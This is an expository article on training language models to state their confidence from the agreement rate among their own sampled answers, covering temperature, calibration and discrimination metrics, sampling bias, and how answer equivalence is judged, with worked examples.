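# Training language models to state confidence from agreement among their own sampled answers

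## Stated confidence and how it is trained and measured

A large language model is a program that continues text. It can answer a question and, if asked, state how likely the answer is to be right, such as "80%" or "fairly sure". Researchers call this statement verbalized confidence. It matters to readers who cannot check the answer, and to software that uses it to decide when to pass a question to a person or a stronger model. Without further training, models often state confidence poorly. One remedy is to train the model on examples that pair each answer with a suitable confidence. A common way to choose that confidence is to ask the model the same question many times and calculate the share of its answers that agree with a chosen one. This share is called the agreement rate, or an agreement label when it is used as a training target. Most of the method's difficulties arise because the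 agreement rate can differ from the probability that the answer is correct.

### Why one model gives different answers

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T), where the sum runs over all tokens j

The program then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step. This process is called sampling. The user sets T, which is called the temperature. Suppose three tokens have scores 2, 1 and 0. The first has a probability of about 87% at T = 0.5, 67% at T = 1 and 51% at T = 2. A model's sampled answers therefore become more varied as the temperature rises, so how often they agree depends partly on the experimenter's choice of T.

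As T approaches zero, the probability of the top token approaches one. In this limit, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. The greedy answer may differ from the most common sampled answer, because greedy decoding follows one line of reasoning, while many different lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from Google's PaLM-540B. The problem asks for the distance between Henry's two stops on a 60-mile ride if he stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The greedy solution subtracted 20 from 60 and gave 40, while two sampled solutions with different wording both gave the correct answer, 25.

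### Confidence as text

Supervised fine-tuning trains a pretrained language model further on pairs of an input and a desired output. Each step adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens of the desired output more probable after that input. Developers use it as part of turning a text predictor into an assistant, and models that have learned to follow requests are called "instruction-tuned". To train confidence, the input is a question and the desired output is an answer with a confidence level attached. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) was the first paper to show that this could work. Its GPT-3 model learned to write "90% confidence" or "high confidence" after its answers. These levels matched the model's accuracy well, though less well on different kinds of questions from those in training.

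The model already computes token probabilities, which could serve as a measure of confidence, but many commercial systems do not reveal them. A deeper problem is that a token probability concerns the next word rather than the truth of the whole claim. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", which is false but has high token probabilities because each word fits well after the words before it. Verbalized confidence is at least supposed to concern the claim, and it takes only one run of the model.

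Instruction-tuned models often state nearly the same confidence for every answer. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven small open-weight models to answer 524 trivia questions and give a confidence from 0 to 100 after each answer. The models were two versions of Llama 3, two of Qwen 2.5, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and a Llama model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek R1. On average, the models gave a confidence of 95 or more for 91.7% of their answers, although most of them got only 59% to 76% of the questions right. Two never gave a confidence below 50. Replacing the numbers with ten verbal categories did not help, and five of the seven models rarely answered correctly under that prompt. The test used one bare prompt and greedy decoding, and Cacioli notes that a richer prompt might produce better numbers from the same models.

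Small models that reason at length before answering also tend to state high confidence, whether or not they are right. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses gave a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers clustered at the top of the scale along with right ones. Size alone does not prevent this. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, found that the confidence stated by untuned GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B clustered at values such as 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95.

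The strongest models vary in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 commercial models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of which could be answered only by someone who had been at a particular place on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole confidence range, and its answers were more often correct when its confidence was higher. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite nearly always gave a confidence either near 25%, the chance of a blind guess among four options, or between 80% and 100%. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) used a small chart-reading quiz, with 102 scored answers per model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro had almost identical average confidence, 97.9 and 97.8, but the first was right 97.1% of the time and the second 84.3%.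 Anthropic's Fable 5 matched GPT-5.6-sol's accuracy with an average confidence of only 89.3, so it was underconfident. Saturation is well established for small open models under plain prompting, but these results show that it does not occur in all language models.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence can go wrong in two separate ways, and the training methods do not always fix both.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. If a model says 80% on a hundred questions, about eighty of those answers should be right. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, commonly ten bins of equal width, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to the number of answers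 in it:

ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|, where the sum runs over all bins b

Here n(b) is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total number of answers. An ECE of zero is perfect. ECE depends somewhat on the choice of bins. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), for example, added an eleventh bin for answers given with complete certainty. ECE also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, which matters in practice. Across the 11 models that Michael and colleagues tested, average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, but the models were overconfident on hard question sets and mostly underconfident on easy ones.

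Discrimination is the ability to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The standard measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Assigning confidence at random gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

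Now take ten answers, five right and five wrong, and two imaginary models that differ only in the confidence they attach.

| | Confidence on the 5 right answers | Confidence on the 5 wrong answers | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 85% | 1.0 | 0.45 |
| Model B | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |

Model A ranks the answers perfectly, because in all 25 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right one has the higher stated confidence. But it is poorly calibrated. The answers at 95% are all correct, a gap of 0.05, and those at 85% are all wrong, a gap of 0.85. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.45. Model B is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

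A is a better starting point than B. Anyone with a batch of scored answers can discover that the answers A gives 85% confidence are wrong, and adjust its numbers accordingly. This wouldn't work for B, because it gives every answer the same number. Cacioli makes the same point about the saturated models, that later rescaling cannot restore distinctions missing from their stated confidence.

A third measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), averaged over the answers. It penalizes both kinds of failure, and lower is better. Model A scores 0.36, worse than model B's 0.25, despite its perfect ranking. Guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence each time would score 0.1875. Five of the 15 models in *ConfidenceBench* scored worse than that.

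Milder cases like model A occur in practice. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra greatly overestimated how many of 100 conjectures in geometric analysis it could resolve, but its confidence still ranked the promising ones usefully. A mathematician could use those numbers to choose where to begin, but not to predict success. Before any confidence training, GPT-4.1-mini had an AUROC of 0.75 and an ECE of 0.41 on trivia, according to Steyvers and colleagues. On grade-school mathematics, both its ranking and its calibration were poor, with an AUROC of 0.53 and an ECE of 0.75.

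Training a model to report its own errors is useful only if the model has some information about them, and there is good evidence that it does. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) examined Gemma 3 4B, which gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia answers. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, while the spread of its probabilities over the first token of the answer reached 0.701. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activations reached 0.837 at best. The classifier had learned from answers already marked right or wrong, which gives it a slight advantage in this comparison, but the gap is large, and the stated confidence leaves out much of the information in the network.

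### Where a confidence label comes from

Most fine-tuning data have a target answer that is right for every model. "Canberra" is the correct answer to a question about Australia's capital, whichever model is being trained. The right confidence in that answer, however, depends on how reliably the particular model answers such questions, and it changes when the model is retrained. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that ground-truth confidence scores do not exist, so researchers make substitutes. Even when the true probability is available, it depends on the model's own answer. Michael and colleagues asked models to guess a person's age at death and to state the chance that the guess fell within a given number of years. Life tables provided the true probability for whichever age the model guessed. For the narrowest range, the models stated a probability of 34.2% on average,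 while the true probability was 9.6%.

The oldest substitute is the model's average accuracy on a group of similar questions, which becomes the label for every question in the group. Li and colleagues object that this treats all the questions in a group as equally hard. Sampled accuracy is the fraction of the model's sampled answers to a single question that match the known correct answer. Cacioli's Gemma study sampled ten answers per question at temperature 0.7 and converted the number correct into a percentage, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The agreement rate is also measured per question, but it compares the sampled answers only with each other, so it needs no answer key. A model that reports this rate accurately is called faithful in the literature, even when its answers are false.

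Both sampling methods require extra computation and give noisy estimates, which is one reason Li and colleagues argue for doing without labels based on them. Their method scores the stated confidence directly against whether a single answer was right. This avoids repeated sampling but still requires an answer key, so the agreement rate remains appealing when no key exists. The term "self-consistency" can mean either the agreement rate or sampled accuracy. Cacioli uses it for a count of correct answers, which is sampled accuracy.

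The term "self-consistency" comes from Wang, Wei and colleagues, who were trying to improve answers rather than train confidence. They sampled 40 worked solutions to each problem and kept the most common final answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, this majority vote raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. They also found that the share of solutions agreeing with the majority answer correlated closely with accuracy, and suggested that low agreement could indicate low confidence.

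A year later, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, used disagreement to detect invented facts in longer text. They had GPT-3 write 238 short biographies at temperature 0, then sampled 20 more versions of each at temperature 1 and checked every sentence of the original against them. They expected facts the model had learned to recur across versions and invented ones to vary. Also in 2023, Xiong and colleagues used the share of matching answers as a confidence score and compared it with verbalized confidence.

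Agreement became a training target in 2024 with *SaySelf*, which trained models to express finer-grained confidence than the yes-or-no and group-level labels used in earlier work. According to Li and colleagues, it derived its targets from consistency across several responses. Steyvers and colleagues later built their training data from the share of samples that match the most frequent answer.

All of this work assumes that correct answers agree across samples and wrong ones vary. Wang, Wei and colleagues proposed this as a hypothesis about reasoning. Majority voting only needs it to hold most of the time, but exceptions matter more when agreement is used as a training label. If a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, the label is 100%, and fine-tuning teaches the model to state 100% confidence in that answer.

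## How the agreement rate is computed from sampled answers

To label one question, a researcher gives the model the same prompt N times at a temperature above zero and collects the answers. The researcher then chooses a reference answer, counts how many of the sampled answers mean the same thing, and divides by N:

agreement rate = (1/N) × Σ m(i), where the sum runs over the N sampled answers

Here m(i) is 1 if answer i means the same as the reference and 0 if it doesn't. Researchers commonly draw between 10 and 50 answers per question.

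The rate is an estimate of a probability. A language model assigns probabilities to strings of text, and "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are three different strings. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, define the probability of a meaning as the total probability of all the strings that express it:

P(meaning) = Σ p(string), where the sum runs over all strings with that meaning

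This sum covers too many strings to compute directly. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) makes the same point about models that reason before answering, where the sum would have to include every line of reasoning that ends in the answer. Sampling avoids the problem because each string turns up about as often as its probability implies. If all the strings that mean Paris have a combined probability of 0.7, about 70% of the answers in a large sample will mean Paris.

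### Choosing the reference answer

The formula leaves the reference answer open, and researchers have filled the gap in different ways. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a developer asks a model for the capital of Myanmar and draws these ten answers:

Yangon, Rangoon, Mandalay, Yangon, Naypyidaw, Rangoon, Mandalay, Yangon, Rangoon, Mandalay

Rangoon is an older English name for Yangon, so six answers name that city, three name Mandalay and one names Naypyidaw. Suppose also that the model's greedy answer is Mandalay. This can happen even though Yangon is the more common answer, because greedy decoding compares tokens rather than meanings, and Yangon's probability is split between two names.

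| Reference answer | Matches | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Modal answer (Yangon) | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| Greedy answer (Mandalay) | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| Each "Yangon" or "Rangoon" sample, compared with the other nine | 5 of 9 | 56% |
| Each "Mandalay" sample, compared with the other nine | 2 of 9 | 22% |
| The "Naypyidaw" sample, compared with the other nine | 0 of 9 | 0% |

Steyvers and colleagues measure agreement with the most common answer. They drew ten answers per question at temperature 1, and in their example, a most common answer that appears six times gets a score of 0.6. Before counting, they had to group the answers, which is easy for multiple-choice letters and numbers but requires a judgement about meaning for free text.

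Comparing each sample with the greedy answer avoids the need to cluster the samples. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) generated one greedy answer and 20 sampled answers at temperature 1 for each question, so each question needed only 20 comparisons. They describe the result as the probability of the largest cluster, but this is true only if the greedy answer belongs to that cluster. In the Myanmar example it doesn't, and the label of 30% is the share of samples that match the greedy answer, Mandalay. That may still be the right number to train on. If users will see greedy answers, they need to know how often the samples agree with the greedy answer, even when another answer is more common.

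Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, label every sampled answer in turn. Ten samples therefore give ten training examples, six of them about Yangon, and the data keep the model's original mix of answers. Greedy decoding would have distorted that mix, so they avoided it. They also leave each answer out of its own count, because an answer always matches itself. Suppose an answer's meaning has probability p. The other N − 1 samples match it with probability p each, so including the answer itself would make the average label

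(1 + (N − 1)p) / N = p + (1 − p) / N

If each answer counts as agreeing with itself, the expected agreement rate at p = 0.6 and N = 10 is 0.64 instead of 0.6. The effect is larger for rare answers. "Naypyidaw", which appears only once, would get 10% although none of the other nine samples matches it.

Eikema and colleagues also differ from the others by counting contradictions. They define confidence as one minus the rate at which other samples contradict the answer, so a sample that is merely compatible with the answer counts in its favor. A vague sample such as "a city in Myanmar" contradicts neither Yangon nor Mandalay, so it would raise the confidence label of both. In the example, all the different cities contradict one another, so the two ways of counting give the same result.

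More than one choice of reference answer is reasonable, but the confidence label should describe the answer it accompanies. Pairing the greedy answer, Mandalay, with the modal answer's 60% label would train the model to state 60% confidence in an answer it gives only about 30% of the time.

### Sampling error

Even with a suitable reference, ten samples give only a rough estimate. Suppose the researcher fixes the reference before sampling, as with a greedy answer, and the model gives that meaning with probability p. Each m(i) is then like the toss of a biased coin, with mean p and variance p(1 − p). The samples are independent, so the sum of N of them has variance N × p(1 − p). Dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N², which leaves p(1 − p)/N. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the label and the true p:

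standard error = √(p(1 − p) / N)

At p = 0.6 and N = 10, the standard error of the agreement rate is √0.024, or about 0.15. About one time in three, the label for such a question would be at most 40% or at least 80%. The standard error falls to 0.11 with 20 samples and 0.07 with 50. Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples.

The error is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks toward zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Even so, many questions labelled 100% will have a true probability somewhat below that, because a model that gives one answer 90% of the time has a 35% chance of giving it ten times in a row. Steyvers and colleagues found that scores of 1 were disproportionately common, which they attributed to overconfidence. Using only ten samples per question probably also produced some of those scores.

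Ni and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well the agreement rate separates right answers from wrong ones for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. Averaged over five question sets, AUROC was 0.680 with two samples, 0.714 with five, 0.728 with ten and 0.736 with twenty. Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, found a similar pattern with GPT-3.5-turbo. On three of four datasets, its Brier score improved sharply over the first three to five samples and usually levelled off after 15 to 20. Ten samples therefore rank answers nearly as well as twenty, although noise may still leave any single label far off. A model trained on many such labels is less sensitive to the number of samples than the labels themselves are.

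### Why the modal share is too high in small samples

Sampling error makes some labels too high and others too low, so it averages out over many questions. Using the modal answer also biases the average label upward, and averaging over more questions does not remove this bias.

With two samples, the modal share is 100% if they agree and 50% if they differ. Suppose the model spreads its answers evenly over ten meanings, each with a probability of 10%. Two samples then agree one time in ten, so the average label is 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 50% = 55%, more than five times the true probability of 10%.

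This happens because the researcher chooses the reference after seeing the samples and picks the most frequent answer. In every batch, that answer's share (the modal share) is at least as large as the share of the truly most probable meaning. The most probable meaning's share equals its probability on average, so the average modal share is at least that high, and it is higher if another answer is sometimes more frequent by chance. If two meanings each have a probability of 50%, the average modal share is 75% with two samples, 62% with ten, 59% with twenty and 56% with fifty.

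When one meaning dominates the sampled answers, it is the most common meaning in almost every batch, so the modal share has almost no upward bias. The bias is largest on questions where the model's answers vary most, which are the questions that should supply the low-confidence training examples. A researcher can remove the bias by choosing the modal answer from one batch of samples and counting its matches in a second batch, but this requires more sampling.

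The modal share also can't fall below 1/N, because the modal answer always matches itself. Steyvers and colleagues count eleven possible scores for ten samples, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, but a score of 0 cannot occur with their method. It can occur when the samples are compared with a greedy answer, because the greedy answer isn't one of the samples. Multiple-choice questions raise the minimum further. Ding (2026) points out in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that four answer options keep the share near 25% or above even if the model answers at random. With ten samples the minimum is 30%, because some option must receive at least three of the ten answers. A label of 30% thus reflects near-total disagreement on a four-option question, but on an open question it could reflect a real preference for one answer among many.

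The most common answer in a small sample can also differ from the one a very large sample would give. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) found that it took more samples for the two to match when the model's answers were less concentrated on a single answer.

### What temperature does to the label

More samples reduce both of these errors but don't remove the effect of temperature, which changes the probability being estimated. If the three tokens in the earlier sampling example were complete answers, raising T from 0.5 to 2 would lower the top answer's label from 87% to 51%, even with unlimited samples. The model is the same in both cases, and each label matches the top answer's probability at that temperature.

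*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* describes the same effect in models that reason before answering, where lower temperatures make the final answers more consistent but reduce the variety of reasoning behind them. Temperatures near zero are useless for labelling because every sample is then the greedy answer, so every question gets a label of 100%.

*Revisiting Self-Consistency* found that as temperature rose, single answers became less accurate but a majority vote over a very large sample became more accurate, with the best results often near a temperature of 1. The most common answer can therefore become more reliable while its share of the samples, and so its confidence label, falls.

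Temperature 1 is a sensible convention and arguably the most neutral choice, since it leaves the model's probabilities as training set them. Nakkiran and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect those probabilities to match how often the model is right. Suppose a model puts 70% on its top meaning for some group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Lowering the probability of every string with the top meaning would reduce the error that pretraining minimizes. Pretraining should therefore remove such mismatches, as long as the model can predict how its answers will be distributed before it starts to write. In their tests, which took 50 samples per question at temperature 1, models with pretraining alone were well calibrated in this sense when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Many instruction-tuned models, the kind developers usually want to train to state confidence,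 were overconfident, so sampling at temperature 1 does not guarantee a calibrated label.

Steyvers and colleagues and Ni and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, Cacioli at 0.7, and Lyu and colleagues at 0.4. An agreement rate of 60% at one temperature isn't directly comparable with 60% at another, even for the same model and question.

### Entropy and the gap between the top two answers

The agreement rate depends only on the share of samples that give the most common answer. If half the samples give that answer, the rate is 50% whether the other half agree on one other answer or are spread over many. Lyu and colleagues compared the agreement rate with two measures that use more of the distribution of answers.

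One of them is based on entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread over the clusters. Where p(k) is the share of cluster k and K is the number of different answers found, the measure is

entropy-based confidence = 1 − (−Σ p(k) log p(k)) / log K

One measure is 0 when the K answers are equally common and approaches 1 as one answer's share approaches 100%. The other, which Lyu and colleagues call the first-second distance, is the share of the most common answer minus the share of the second most common.

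They illustrate the difference with two distributions over ten answers in which the top answer has 50% each time. Working out the measures for both gives the following:

| Distribution over ten answers | Top share | Entropy-based confidence | Gap between top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 49%, and 1% divided among the other eight | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| 50%, and about 5.6% for each of the other nine | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.44 |

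Both new measures separate the two cases, but they rank them in opposite orders. The model is more certain in the first case as measured by entropy, because it has narrowed ten answers down to two, but more certain in the second as measured by the gap, because no other answer comes close in frequency to the most common one. The choice of measure depends on what "certain" should mean. The gap is a good guide to whether a new batch of samples would produce the same most common answer, while entropy is a better guide to how many possibilities remain open.

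The gap and entropy have little practical advantage over the plain agreement rate. Lyu and colleagues tested eleven models on nine reasoning datasets, with 40 samples per question. GPT-4's average Brier score was 0.114 with the gap, 0.116 with entropy, 0.119 with the agreement rate, and 0.154 with the better of two kinds of verbalized confidence. For Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, the agreement rate was best at 0.151 and entropy was the worst of the three at 0.175. The agreement rate was also best for most of the open-weight models.

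Lyu and colleagues suspect that the other measures worked better than agreement for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo because those models were trained on human preferences. They could test this only on two versions of the open model Olmo 7B. After such training, the score for agreement worsened from 0.239 to 0.268, while the score for entropy barely changed, from 0.250 to 0.253. The gap may work better partly because it can never exceed the top share, so it gives lower confidence to a model whose samples agree too readily.

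*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found that the usual estimate of entropy over answer clusters is too low at typical sample sizes. Small samples often miss rare answers, so the model's answers seem less varied than they are. Like the bias in the modal share, this makes the model look too certain. A correction for unseen answers helps, but it sometimes makes the estimate too high when a very rare answer happens to appear early.

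The agreement rate has two further advantages as a training label. It estimates the probability of a particular answer, so a developer can write it as a percentage, whereas an entropy-based score of 0.67 is not a probability. It can also differ between answers to the same question. In the Myanmar example, the entropy-based confidence (0.18) and the gap (0.30) each describe all ten samples together, so neither provides separate numbers for Yangon and Mandalay.

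### Agreement and sampled accuracy

The calculations so far in the Myanmar example don't use the correct answer, Naypyidaw. The model gave that answer in one of ten samples, so its sampled accuracy is 10%. The modal label of 60% and the greedy label of 30% both belong to wrong answers.

Sampled accuracy is computed in the same way as the agreement rate, except that the samples are compared with the known correct answer instead of the modal answer. The two are therefore equal whenever the modal answer is correct. If Yangon were the capital, both would be 60%. If the modal answer is wrong, only the remaining samples can be correct, so an agreement rate of 60% means that sampled accuracy is between 0% and 40%. The possible difference grows with agreement. When all the samples agree, the agreement rate is 100% whether sampled accuracy is 100% or 0%.

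Ding compared the two quantities using 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question at temperature 1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions, the full-size GPT-4.1 had an average modal share of 89%, but its modal answer was correct only 48% of the time. On AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, the figures were 46% and 17%.

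Ding's third quantity is needed because the chance that one randomly drawn answer is right (sampled accuracy) can differ from the chance that the modal answer is right. Suppose a model gives the correct answer in four samples out of ten and a different wrong answer in each of the other six. Agreement and sampled accuracy are both 40%, yet a majority vote would get this question right. The better target again depends on which answer the model will actually give.

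The term "self-consistency" is used for both the agreement rate and sampled accuracy, which makes the two easy to confuse. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) sampled ten solutions to each problem in a set of grade-school mathematics questions. They computed what they call a self-consistency label by counting the solutions whose final answer matches the official one, so the label is sampled accuracy. Cacioli uses the term in the same way, and adds that the targets come from the model's own sampling distribution rather than from an external source of correct answers. The samples do come from the model, but counting the correct ones requires an answer key.

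Sampled accuracy and modal share can give the same question very different labels. In Cacioli's training set of 2,000 trivia questions, there were 729 that the model never answered correctly in ten attempts. Sampled accuracy for these questions is zero, which Cacioli's scale converts to a target of 5%. Their modal share could be anything from 10%, if all ten wrong answers differed, to 100%, if the model gave the same wrong answer every time.

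## How two answers are judged to agree

The agreement rate depends on the rule for what counts as a match. In the Myanmar example, someone had to know that Rangoon and Yangon are the same city. A researcher with thousands of questions to label leaves these decisions to a program, often called a judge, which may be a few lines of code or a language model. If the judge is too strict or too loose, the labels will be inaccurate no matter how many samples the researcher draws.

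### Comparing strings

The simplest method is to count two answers as agreeing only if they are identical strings. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) give an example in which a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The top answer's agreement rate is about 50% when comparing strings, but about 90% when comparing meanings.

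Text normalization removes some of these differences. Before comparing the answers, the code converts them to lower case and strips punctuation, extra spaces and words such as "the". "The Beatles." then matches "beatles", but "It's Paris" still doesn't match "Paris", and "JFK" doesn't match "John F. Kennedy".

Exact matching can miss many correct answers. Kuhn and colleagues marked answers from OPT-30B, an open-weight model, against the answer keys of two question sets. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, exact matching accepted 39.4% of the answers. A looser rule that required only some overlap in wording accepted 50.6%, and it agreed with human marking 96% of the time in a check of 200 answers. On CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage, the figures were 64.6% and 82.4%. On both sets, exact matching missed about a fifth of the answers that the looser rule accepted. Comparing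 two sampled answers with each other, rather than with a key, raises the same problem.

Exact matching would also lower the confidence labels more for answers that can be written in many ways, such as a person's name or a date, than for answers with few variants, such as "7". A model trained on those labels would learn to state less confidence in the answers with more variants, even when its sampled answers all meant the same thing.

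String matching is enough when the format leaves only one way to write each answer. The code extracts the chosen letter for multiple-choice questions and the final number for mathematics problems, treating "1,000" and "1000" as equal. Steyvers and colleagues trained on multiple-choice, numerical and trivia questions, and used a language model to group the trivia answers.

### Comparing meanings

Kuhn and colleagues count two answers as equivalent if each entails the other. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Paris is the capital of France" and "France's capital is Paris" entail each other. "She lives in Paris" entails "She lives in France", but not the other way around, so these two aren't equivalent.

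Their judge was DeBERTa-large, a small language model that other researchers had trained to classify pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Kuhn and colleagues put the question in front of each answer, because "Paris" alone makes no claim that could entail anything. Their algorithm then builds the clusters one answer at a time:

1. The first sampled answer starts the first cluster.
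2. The program compares the next answer with the first member of each existing cluster, checking entailment in both directions.
3. If both checks succeed, the answer joins that cluster. If it matches no cluster, it starts a new one.
4. The program repeats this for the remaining answers.

Each cluster's share of the samples is the agreement rate for its answer. If ten answers all differ, the algorithm compares 45 pairs and makes 90 entailment checks, but it usually needs far fewer checks. On TriviaQA, ten answers from OPT-30B formed an average of 1.9 clusters when the model answered correctly and 3.9 when it answered incorrectly.

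Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, kept this algorithm but used GPT-3.5 as the judge for sentence-length answers. They gave it the question and two answers and asked whether the first answer entails the second. They chose GPT-3.5 partly because its decisions agreed well with human raters' decisions.

A language model can also group all the answers in a single call. The prompt lists the question and the numbered answers, and the model returns the groups. This takes fewer calls than checking pairs, and the model can use the full range of answers to decide how fine the groups should be. But models sometimes drop or repeat items in a list, so the code should check that every answer appears in exactly one group.

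Ni and colleagues compared each sample only with the greedy answer, so they didn't need to cluster the samples. Their judge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, made 20 comparisons per question, while clustering 20 answers can take up to 190. These comparisons don't show how the samples that differ from the greedy answer divide among other answers, but labeling the greedy answer doesn't require that.

### Answers that differ in detail

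These methods give similar results when answers are either paraphrases or plainly different. Answers that differ in detail are harder. Suppose a model's greedy answer to "Where was Charles Darwin born?" is "Shrewsbury", which is correct, and its ten sampled answers are:

"Shrewsbury", "Shrewsbury.", "In Shrewsbury", "He was born in Shrewsbury", "Shropshire", "Shropshire", "England", "England", "Kent", "Kent"

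Shrewsbury is a town in the English county of Shropshire, and Darwin later lived in Kent, another English county. Exact string matching gives the greedy answer a label of 10%. Normalization removes the full stop from the second sample and raises the label to 20%. Two-way entailment groups all four Shrewsbury answers together, for a label of 40%. A judge that treated all places in England as the same would give 100%. Splitting answers too finely lowers the label and merging them too freely raises it, and in this example the label ranges from 10% to 100%.

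The "Shropshire" and "England" samples are difficult to judge because they neither repeat "Shrewsbury" nor conflict with it. Eikema and colleagues count a sample in an answer's favor unless it contradicts the answer, so both would count. Their prompts illustrate how this differs from equivalence, using the question of where Barack Obama was born. The equivalence prompt lists "Honolulu" and "Hawaii" as answers that are not equivalent, while the contradiction prompt lists the same pair as answers that do not contradict each other.

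A third rule would count the samples that entail the answer, whether or not the answer entails them. The table shows the label each rule would give each of the four places if that place were the greedy answer.

| Greedy answer | Each entails the other | Sample entails the answer | Sample doesn't contradict the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrewsbury | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Shropshire | 20% | 60% | 80% |
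| England | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Kent | 20% | 20% | 40% |

Two-way entailment gives "England" only 20%, which is far too low as a measure of the model's confidence that the statement is true, since all ten samples imply that Darwin was born there. Counting every sample that doesn't contradict an answer avoids this problem, but it counts the two "England" samples toward both "Shrewsbury" and "Kent". Those answers then get 80% and 40%, which add up to 120% even though they can't both be true.

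One-way entailment gives "England" 100% without counting any sample toward two incompatible places. It is still cautious, because it doesn't count the vaguer samples toward "Shrewsbury". If the model had named a town every time, Shrewsbury's share could have been anywhere from 40% to 80%, depending on which towns replaced "Shropshire" and "England". One-way entailment gives the bottom of this range and non-contradiction gives the top. A researcher can narrow the range by asking for a fixed level of detail, as in "In which town was Charles Darwin born?"

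Farquhar and colleagues describe a case where their method separated answers too finely. When they asked Llama 2 Chat 70B when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some samples gave only the year 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The method put these in different clusters and wrongly flagged the answer as probably made up. They note that whether an answer gave the day or only the year probably didn't matter for this question.

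Refusals are also difficult to judge. In their contradiction prompt, Eikema and colleagues tell the judge that a sample avoiding the question contradicts nothing. If five of ten samples name David Beckham as a team's top scorer and the other five tell the user to search the web, the confidence label for Beckham is 100% under this rule and 50% under equivalence. The lower label seems better, since a model that declines to answer half the time is hardly certain. Farquhar and colleagues took the opposite approach in their work on biographies, treating the model's uncertainty as maximal if more than half of the answers to a question contained a word or phrase such as "unknown" or "not provided".

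### Why the order of comparison can matter

If A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. The clustering algorithm relies on this transitivity when it compares a new answer with only one member of each cluster. A judge's decisions may not be transitive, however, because small differences it overlooks can add up. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their judge sometimes accepts pairs that aren't quite equivalent, so the clusters might depend on the order of the answers. They found no noticeable problem in practice, because most cases were clear-cut.

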